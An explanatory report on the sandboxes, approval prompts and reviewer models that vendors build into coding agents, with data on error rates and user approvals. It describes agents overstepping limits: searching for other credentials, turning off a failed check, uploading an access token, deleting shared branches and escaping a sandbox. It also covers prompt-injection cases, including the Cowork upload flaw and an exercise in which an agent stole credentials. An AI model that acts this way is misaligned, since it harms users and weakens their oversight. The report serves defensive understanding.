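# Safety layers that vendors build into commercial AI agents: sandboxes, approval prompts and review by a second model

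## What the safety layers are and what they guard against

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task, for example by running commands, editing files or operating a browser. Two of the main commercial agents, Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, write software. Both can run on a developer's own machine, where a wrong command can delete work, leak a password or break a service that other people depend on, so both companies include safety layers. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network and processes that the agent's commands can reach. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs. A reviewer model, the newest layer, is a separate model call that allows or blocks the action in the person's place.

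The vendor, the company that sells the agent, builds these safety layers and also publishes much of the evidence on how well they work. Anyone deciding how much to let an agent do needs to know what each layer can stop and who tested it.

### The path of a tool call

A language model produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions and enforces limits on them. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

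The model and the harness work in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for Codex. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final answer. A tool call asks the harness to carry out one action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries it out, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which may reply with another call. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. The harness is ordinary software and always sits between the model's request and any effect on the world, so a vendor can put a check there.

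The two products place their checks at different points. In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model replaces most approval prompts. *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code manual, gives the order of checks in this mode. The harness first compares the call with any rules the user has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. It then allows reads and edits inside the project folder, with a few exceptions. Nearly everything else, especially shell commands, goes to the reviewer model. The sandbox works separately from this sequence and limits what a command can reach while it is running.

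Codex's first safety layer is a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the agent's local commands, typically to the current project folder, with network access off, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Under Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, a reviewer model decides those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the setting "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox's limits stay the same.

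*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review, so the sandbox was the only one of the three layers that applied to them. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

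The layers also fail differently. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates limits on the agent's environment, which cap what it can reach, from training and reviewer models, which only influence what it tends to do. Approval by a person belongs in the second group because it is also fallible. The two groups overlap in practice, because an approval can let a Claude Code command run outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's protection then depends on how sound those approvals are.

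### How the layers came about

Approval prompts came first. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to prompts after answering many of them. On 20 October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced a sandbox built on operating system features and reported that it cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

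The reviewer model followed on 24 March 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the setting as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve it first. OpenAI released Auto-review in the second half of April. Both vendors made much the same argument, that users who tired of prompts were switching to modes with no checks and that a reviewer that sometimes errs is better than none. There was also a commercial reason, since an agent that seldom stops to ask can work for hours unattended, and Anthropic advertises the extra output.

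Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and an update of 22 October extended the change to most Claude apps from the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, so users who wanted approval prompts instead of the reviewer model had to choose them. Scripted runs, which a program starts with no user present, still began in Manual mode, where the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

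### What can go wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and illustrates some with incidents from an internal log.

The log mostly records overeager actions, which are harmful steps an agent takes to finish its task that go beyond what the user authorized. These are hard to catch because each looks like reasonable problem-solving taken a step too far. One agent hit a login error partway through a job and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, another agent tried again with the check switched off. A third prepared to post a script to an outside code-sharing service to share it for debugging. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one tried to alter a live production database.

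In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The log's "cancel my job" case comes close to this. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Mistakes are hard to distinguish from overeagerness, and the command alone doesn't show which one occurred. Anthropic describes one deletion of shared branches as both a misread instruction and overeagerness.

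In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.

The remaining cause on Anthropic's list is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. That claim is about motive, which is harder to observe than an action such as a deletion. The company has also reported Claude models escaping a sandbox to complete a task. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review to guard against a misaligned model, because a model that hides its intent could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

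Anthropic also includes misuse by the user, which covers carelessness as well as malice. A user may tell the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The user may also be tricked. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of the prompt's routine-looking steps sent cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. A check that compares the agent's action with the user's request would have found no mismatch, because the user had made the request. Anthropic concluded that only environmental limits on outgoing traffic and on which files the agent could read could have stopped the theft.

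### One request through all three layers

In the branch deletion case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in Git, the version-control system that Claude Code works with. Some exist only on the developer's machine, and others sit on a shared server, the remote, where colleagues use them too. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local ones.

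A sandbox with network access off prevents an agent from deleting remote branches, even if no one is paying attention, because the command cannot contact the server. The agent can still delete every local branch if the sandbox permits writes throughout the project folder, where those branches are stored. Remote branches are also at risk if the server is on the allowlist, the list of destinations that the agent may use without further checks. A developer who wants the agent to upload its work will probably put the server on that list, and a filter that checks only the destination then allows deletions as well as uploads. The web version of Anthropic's Claude Code sets a narrower limit by passing all git traffic through an intermediary program that inspects it. Anthropic says the program checks, for instance, that the agent pushes only to the branch configured for the session, so an attempt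 to delete other branches should fail.

When approval prompts are on, the harness shows the command to the user, and only the user knows which branches the request meant. Users can refuse the command if they read it and notice that it targets the remote. But a command that deletes branches by pattern may not list the branches it will delete or show whose work is on them. Users also approve well over 90% of prompts, which suggests that many do not read them closely. The prompt may never appear at all if the user wrote a rule months ago that allows such git commands. Auto mode suspends only rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so a narrower rule like this one would also let the command bypass the reviewer model.

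If the command reaches the reviewer model, Anthropic says auto mode would block it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The Claude Code manual now also lists a general rule against deleting things that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. The task can continue after a block, since the agent receives a reason and can ask the user which branches to remove.

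The reviewer model would probably block the deletion, but it might not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but took something the user had said as consent. In Anthropic's example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite a branch's history. It could misread "Clean up old branches" in the same way. The reviewer also receives no tool output, so it cannot check the list the agent chose from. If the user had named the branches, the reviewer could have approved the deletion even if the user was wrong about what they contained.

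In Codex the remote deletion would reach Auto-review because it needs the network. A local deletion that the sandbox permits would not reach it.

### Miss rate and false-block rate

Any check that relies on judgment makes two kinds of error, and vendors report a rate for each. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous:

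| | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | Miss rate: 17% |
| 9,900 harmless actions | 40 | 9,860 | False-block rate: 0.4% |

The check stops 123 actions, about a third of them harmless. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would catch about 8 and miss 2 at the same two rates, but it would still stop 40 harmless actions, so five in six blocks would be false alarms. The damage a user should expect depends as much on how often the agent attempts something dangerous as on the check, and neither rate measures how often that happens.

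The rates in the example are those Anthropic reported for auto mode at its launch, and they are based on very different sample sizes. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by its employees, while the 17% comes from just 52 overeager actions, so a single case changes it by almost two percentage points. Lowering one rate can also raise the other. When Anthropic scored auto mode's first stage, a fast filter, on its own, it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones.

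Some vendors instead publish recall, the share of cases the reviewer catches. OpenAI reports 90.3% recall on overeager actions, which is a miss rate of 9.7%. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's reviewer, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

### Who ran the test

It also matters who produced each figure. A vendor-internal check is one that the vendor designs and runs on its own product. Anthropic's largest study of approval prompts is vendor-internal, even though a research firm recruited the 1,053 paid testers. A commissioned test is one run by an outside firm that the vendor invited or paid. An independent test is one that the vendor neither paid for nor controlled.

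Commissioned tests can have real safeguards, such as withholding test cases from the vendor. Before auto mode became the default, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with simulated misbehavior. After Anthropic made repairs, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, also kept its 72 prompt-injection scenarios from Anthropic. Withholding cases makes it hard for a vendor to tune a product to the test, but it doesn't control which tester the vendor chooses or which results become public.

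It is easy to lose track of which label applies to a test. By the definitions here, the Trajectory Labs test was commissioned. In its announcement, Anthropic says "we commissioned" the test in one place but calls it "an independent evaluation" in another, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeated the word "independent".

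## Limiting what the agent can reach with a sandbox

Setting up a sandbox involves four choices: where the agent's code runs, which files it can read and write, which network destinations it can reach, and where to keep the passwords and keys it needs. A product can be strict about one of these and loose about another. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, starts with no approved network destinations but lets commands read almost every file on the computer.

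### Where the code runs

Running the agent's code on the vendor's servers keeps it off the user's computer. When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, it uses a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Anthropic isolates the container with gVisor, software that sits between a program and the server's kernel, the core of its operating system. The container's files last only for the session. A mistake there can do the user little harm, but the agent also can't work on files on the user's disk. Codex's cloud version and Claude Code on the web also run remotely, using a copy of the user's code.

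Many developers want to run the agent on their own machine, next to their files and tools. The usual choice there is a sandbox built on features of the operating system, which limits a command and every process it starts and adds little delay. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. OpenAI also built a native Windows sandbox for Codex that limits file writes and network access. Claude Code runs commands on Windows with no sandbox unless the user installs the tool inside WSL2, the Linux environment that comes with Windows.

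Claude Code's sandbox has several gaps. According to Anthropic, it is off by default and, when on, covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. MCP servers, add-on programs that give the agent extra tools, run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands anyway, unless someone has changed a setting to make it quit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside with approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the reviewer model. If the user has already written a rule allowing that command, the retry runs without a prompt. An administrator can turn these retries off. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

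Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on the user's computer. Code inside the virtual machine can access only the folders that the user shares. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary because few office workers can judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve exceptions would protect very little.

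In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could let a command run outside it. Claude Code does have such a process, and a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can get it to run a command without the sandbox. But Cowork became unusable whenever something failed while the virtual machine was starting, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left the code execution inside. Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network for any code the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine doesn't contain those servers, so a company that relies on it must also decide which servers its staff may use.

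### The fall in approval prompts

Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. The reduction comes from a setting called auto-allow, which runs most sandboxed commands without asking because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Users can keep the prompts for sandboxed commands, but they then lose most of the reduction.

The figure shows that a sandbox can replace many of the approval decisions that users were tired of making. Anthropic didn't publish how many employees it covers, over what period or for what kinds of work, so another company could see a much smaller or larger drop in prompts. Anthropic's announcement said that the sandbox "safely" reduces prompts, but a count of prompts doesn't measure whether the commands that no longer needed approval were harmless.

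### Which files the agent can read and write

Local sandboxes tend to restrict writing much more than reading. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folder the user adds, but it can read the whole computer except for blocked folders. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also restricts writing more than reading. By default, its agent can read files across the system, but users of version 3.23 or later can limit reading to the project. Codex limits writes to the project and temporary folders. It also checks whether the project folder is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and recommends read-only access if it isn't.

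Broad read access is convenient because development tools use libraries and settings from all over the disk. It also leaves saved passwords and keys within reach, which is one reason Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could read a private key and send it away. It could also regain network access by altering system files if the sandbox had no file limits.

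Some files inside the project folder also need protection. A project can contain settings that control which commands the agent allows, or scripts that run automatically, and a command that rewrote them could loosen the limits on later commands. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, shell startup files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. OpenAI makes the project's Git folder and Codex's configuration folders read-only.

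### Which network destinations it can reach

Turning on Codex's basic network setting gives commands unrestricted network access. Limiting them to particular domains requires a second feature, the network proxy, which is also off by default. For web search, Codex reads an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live ones. This makes the agent less likely to read text an attacker has just planted, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

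In Claude Code, the sandbox sends a command's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that checks each destination against the allowlist. The list starts empty, and with approval prompts on, the first connection to a new domain brings up a prompt. In auto mode, the agent names the domains a command needs, and the reviewer model judges them together with the command. Approved domains are open to that command only.

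Copilot's cloud agent, which GitHub runs on its own service, starts with more destinations open. Its firewall always allows the GitHub hosts the agent needs and, by default, the destinations on a recommended allowlist. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, so the code reviewer can see that the agent tried to reach something unexpected.

Cursor has loosened its default limits on network access. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* described version 2.0 as giving sandboxed commands no network access. By version 2.5, Cursor had a built-in allowlist of default domains. A company's own allowlist replaces the built-in one, so an administrator who wants to keep the default domains has to copy them across.

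A flaw in Anthropic's Cowork showed that an agent can leak files through a domain on its allowlist. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make the agent send the user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's own service, so the allowlist had to include that domain, which also accepts file uploads. The filter checked only the destination, so it let the files through. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function that the domain offers. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token, so a request using someone else's account fails.

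The same problem arises with any domain that many customers share. Cursor's cloud agents upload screenshots and logs to one address at a storage provider. Cursor tells administrators to allow only that exact address, because a wildcard entry would let the agent reach every customer's storage in the region, including an attacker's. Anthropic gives a similar warning about github.com, which many developers will want to allow. OpenAI (2026) published part of its policy for staff use of Codex. The policy blocks a well-known text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, but it automatically allows every subdomain of openai.com. Before copying that rule, an administrator would need to know what those subdomains accept.

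Code in the sandbox may also be able to disguise where a connection goes, because Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the domain name that the command supplies, and by default it can't read encrypted traffic. For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends that companies supply their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

### Where to keep credentials

The best protection for a password or key is to keep it out of the sandbox, so that nothing inside can leak it. Cowork leaves credentials in the computer's password store and gives each session a token with limited powers, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Claude Code on the web also keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox, and the program that inspects its Git traffic adds the real credentials to the requests it accepts. In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts can use secrets and the network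 to install what the project needs, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts.

Protecting credentials takes more effort on a developer's own machine. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user or administrator must name each file and variable. They can block a credential, which breaks any tool that needs it, or mask it. With masking, the command receives a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value when a request goes to an approved destination. This depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and on macOS Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them. Masking stops a command from copying the credential but not from using it. An agent with a masked token for a production database could still delete records if the token allows deletion, so the token's permissions matter as much as where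 it is kept.

Credentials also end up inside sandboxes by accident. After testing four coding agents, Dhuri (2026, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*) found that the test software had left keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key, but the mistake had opened a route that the experiment was not meant to include.

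### How the defaults compare

The vendors' documentation from May to October 2026 gives these defaults:

| Product | File access | Network at the start | Who can widen the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with the sandbox on | Writes to project and temporary folders; reads nearly the whole computer | No domains; new ones need approval | The user and, for some limits, the project's own settings files; administrators can lock parts |
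| Claude Cowork | Shared workspace folder and Claude's settings folder | An allowlist that includes Anthropic's service | The user, by sharing folders or adding connectors; company administrators can restrict folders |
| Codex, local | Writes to project and temporary folders | Off | The user, by changing settings or approving a request; administrators can set limits that users can't override |
| Codex, cloud | An isolated container | On during setup, then off | The user, separately for each environment |
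| Cursor, local | Reads and writes in the project; reads across the system | A default list of domains | The user, who can also disable the sandbox; administrators can replace the domain list |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's cloud environment, away from the user's disk | GitHub's hosts and a recommended allowlist | Each repository's administrators, unless the organization takes control |

The last column may matter most to a company, because a strict default protects little if anyone can change it. Copilot users could add destinations to a repository's allowlist or turn the firewall off (GitHub, 2025). In April 2026, GitHub gave organization administrators control of those choices for all their repositories (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). But every setting defaults to "let each repository decide", so an organization that changes nothing has no common policy.

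Claude Code combines some lists from the company, the user and the project, which lets a developer add exceptions to a central policy. The University of Vermont warns in its guide that users can widen the sandbox's read access this way, and it recommends a centrally set permission rule for files the agent should never touch. Anthropic also offers a setting that ignores read exceptions from anyone but the administrator. OpenAI lets its own staff run Codex only in read-only mode or in the mode that limits writing to the workspace.

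Google's products are changing too quickly to assume that old settings still apply. In May 2026 the company announced that consumer users of its coding agent, Gemini CLI, would move to another agent, Antigravity CLI, on 18 June. Customers with paid keys can still use Gemini CLI. A team that switches should test the new agent's limits before relying on them.

### Flaws in the boundary

In three of the flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, the software read and acted on a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. A stranger's project could therefore run code on the user's machine before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code ignore the settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic also warns other developers that a link (a file that points to another location) inside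 a permitted folder can lead outside it, so the software has to find the real location before checking permission.

Anthropic says that the standard components, including gVisor and the software that runs the virtual machines, have been dependable, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. That fits general experience in security, since attackers have been testing the older components for years. But this is the vendor's own account, and it covers only the flaws that somebody found. Outsiders can check part of it because Anthropic published the sandbox code for Claude Code.

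Isolation can also hide what the agent does. Many companies install security software on staff computers to watch for signs of an attack, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which it registers as a single closed process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Codex has a milder form of the problem. It can send activity logs to a company's own system, but this is off by default and doesn't work when network access is off. OpenAI's security team uses alerts from security software to detect unusual activity, and Codex's logs to help explain what the user had asked for and why the agent acted as it did.

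### What a sandbox can't protect

A sandbox doesn't protect what the user deliberately puts inside it, because an agent that needs to edit a project can also delete or corrupt it. Anthropic designed Cowork so that an agent acting against the user could damage only the workspace folder, and it lets the user share a folder as read-only or without permission to delete. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, most actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed, so what the user puts there matters a lot. For ordinary code, a version-controlled copy makes most damage reversible.

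Once a user links Cowork to an outside service, such as an email account or a database, the virtual machine does not limit what the agent can do there. Those limits have to come from the service, for instance through an account that can read the database but not change it.

Some tools don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users exempt them, and an exempt tool has the user's full access. If the tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and use the tool to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends exempting only the specific command that needs it. OpenAI warns of a related risk when Codex runs with full access inside a container. A malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for projects the user trusts.

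### Enforced boundaries and written instructions

Many teams also write their limits in a rules file, a text file in the project that the agent reads along with its task. It might include rules against deleting data or using a password the agent finds. The effect of these rules depends on how the model interprets them, as with any other instruction, while a sandbox restricts the agent's commands regardless of the model's interpretation.

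*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compared the two approaches. Dhuri gave three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the last running a DeepSeek model) small programming tasks, each containing one of four temptations: a forbidden older route that would have worked when the approved service refused the agent's request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send a token away, or a recommendation to install an invented software package. The agents worked with no rules file, a one-page rules file or a neutral file of similar length. For the first three temptations, the no-file and rules-file runs also had a gate in front of the test service, a simple filter with no AI model that blocked a fixed list of requests.

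Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request. In the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, 7 forbidden requests reached the test service, which refused 3 of them.

The experiment can't show whether the rules file changes what agents do when nothing stops them. Dhuri had also planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions without the gate, but a script error put the gate in front of all of them. Each condition had only 15 runs per temptation, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set in advance as the minimum for a verdict. One person wrote the rules, built the projects and did all the scoring. The projects were toy programs of roughly 60 to 125 lines, and the agents ran with approval prompts off and, in Codex's case, without its own sandbox.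 The gate's perfect record is weaker evidence because Dhuri designed both the temptations and the list of requests to block.

The agents interpreted the rules file differently, which is better evidence that such a file is only advice. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the scores of the other agents, which now included Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex had applied one rule, about handling repeated requests safely, to parts of the program where the task didn't ask for it. Dhuri accepts that the wording allowed this reading. The file may have helped in the temptation tasks. In all 5 runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so in one of 5 runs, and the gate stopped it.

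Other studies that Dhuri cites suggest that written rules can have a large effect without being reliable. Xu and Wu found that agents followed a project's actual code over outdated instructions in 4.2% of choices, and that adding one sentence raised this to 91.4%. ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into automatic checks outside the model, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

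Automatic checks require someone to state the rule exactly. Dhuri's gate could block its list of requests because the list was known before the agent started. A team can write "never contact the production database" as a fixed filter, but not "delete only the branches the user meant", because that depends on what the user wanted.

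## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

When a decision depends on what the user wants, the vendor can leave it to a person. The user, or their company's administrator, decides which actions need a person's approval by choosing a mode for the session and writing rules for particular commands.

### Permission modes

Claude Code's permission modes determine what the agent may do before it has to ask. Anthropic offers six:

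| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running commands that only read | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also editing files and running common file commands, including deletion, inside the project | The user gets a prompt |
| Plan | Research, with no edits to the project's code | The agent waits until the user approves a plan |
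| Auto | Reads and edits in the project | A reviewer model decides nearly all of it |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode would run, plus anything the user has allowed in advance | The harness refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the user's whole home folder, still bring a prompt or a refusal |

Accept edits mode suits a developer who would rather check all the changes together at the end. Since it also lets the agent delete project files without asking, the developer needs a version-controlled copy to go back to. A project's settings files can't turn on Bypass permissions mode, so opening a stranger's project can't remove the prompts. Administrators can disable Bypass permissions mode for everyone.

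In Codex, the user sets the approval policy separately from the sandbox. Under the usual policy, on-request, the agent asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI also offers a stricter policy, untrusted, which lets only known-safe read commands run without approval, and a policy called never, which turns prompts off. A company can keep prompts for some kinds of request and automatically refuse others. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, the ChatGPT desktop app simplifies this to three choices: asking the user, letting Auto-review decide or giving the agent full access. The last two appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the app's settings.

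An agent that "runs without prompts" may therefore be very safe or very unsafe. With prompts off, Codex can read files but change nothing if its sandbox is read-only, whereas with full access it can edit any file on the computer and use the network. Similarly, Claude Code's "Don't ask" mode refuses an action that nobody has approved, while its "Bypass permissions" mode runs it.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

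Users can also write rules for particular tools or commands. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt, an ask rule brings up a prompt every time, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Being more specific doesn't give a rule priority, so a company that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service can't make an exception for one that only lists files.

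Deny rules apply in every mode, including Bypass permissions. Ask rules still trigger a prompt in auto mode, so a team can let the reviewer model make most decisions but require a person to approve certain actions, such as uploads to the shared code server.

Command rules are weak because they match text. A deny rule blocks a program when the agent calls it in the usual way, but can miss the same program when the agent calls it differently. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary and recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold. Allow rules tend to fail by covering more than the user intended, like the old Git rule that could let the branch deletion run without a prompt. Claude Code does check each command in a chain separately, so putting a harmless command first doesn't get a dangerous one past the rules.

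### What a yes or a no covers

Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Stopping further prompts saves an allow rule for every future session in that project, and one such approval of a chain of commands can save up to five rules. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. When the prompt can't show everything that a lasting approval would cover, Claude Code offers only a one-time approval.

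Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that Codex and the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot also separate one-time approvals from longer-lasting ones. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They warn vendors against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also click yes when they are tired or running late.

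A refusal can be ambiguous too. In Claude Code, a plain no normally stops the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent treats it as the reason for the refusal and continues. It may then find another route that the user would also have refused. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that Codex, after several refusals during a debugging session, eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. A user who won't let the agent open a password file may also want to rule out anything else that needs the password. Until prompts make that distinction, the user has to explain it in the comment.

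### Approving a whole plan

In Claude Code's Plan mode, the agent studies the project and presents a written plan before it edits anything. The user can approve the plan, edit it or send it back with comments. When approving it, the user also chooses how later actions will be checked, either by handing them to auto mode or by approving each edit. If the user started the session with Bypass permissions available, another approval option turns off all further prompts.

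A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding before it does damage, and developers most often step in to correct misunderstandings. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had requested, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

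An agent still needs checks along the way after a person approves its plan, because one early error can spoil all the steps that follow. In a 48-person study by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

### Purchases, messages and browser actions

An agent that works in a browser or an email account can spend money or send a message, and no sandbox on the user's computer can reverse either. It is also harder to tell which of these actions need approval than it is with shell commands. The text of a command usually shows what it does, whereas a click that pays for an order is technically the same kind of action as a click that opens the next page.

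Sorting actions is easier when the agent reaches a service through a purpose-built tool, which can carry a label. Codex always asks before a call labeled destructive, and it can also ask before calls labeled as having other side effects. In Claude Code, some tools carry a label that requires an answer from the user, and a company can require approval for particular connectors, which link the agent to outside services. Neither an allow rule nor auto mode can give that approval for the user. This protection depends on how well the tools are labeled. If the maker of a payment tool leaves the label off and the company doesn't require approval, the payment goes through the same checks as any other tool call.

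In auto mode, a reviewer model also decides which actions to allow in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. By default, it lets the agent visit an address the user named and blocks browser actions that could send page content, login cookies or credentials to another site. Before giving the agent a logged-in account, anyone who wants to approve each purchase or message personally should check which actions still bring up a prompt.

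### How often people say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands an agent proposes are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because users also reject plans to ask for improvements, and many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

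Many users have also set up their agents to show fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything, or only of users with rules, in which case about half had.

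62% of users had at some point used Bypass permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in Bypass permissions. Some of those sessions may have run inside a container or virtual machine, the only setting in which Anthropic recommends that mode. Even so, a company that sets Manual mode as the default can't assume that its developers approve each command. It also needs to check which rules they have saved and whether they can switch modes.

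### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands get through, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic designed an experiment to measure this. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

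The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Auto mode alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. The other two cells in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode let it through | 6 | 110 |

Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of them, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

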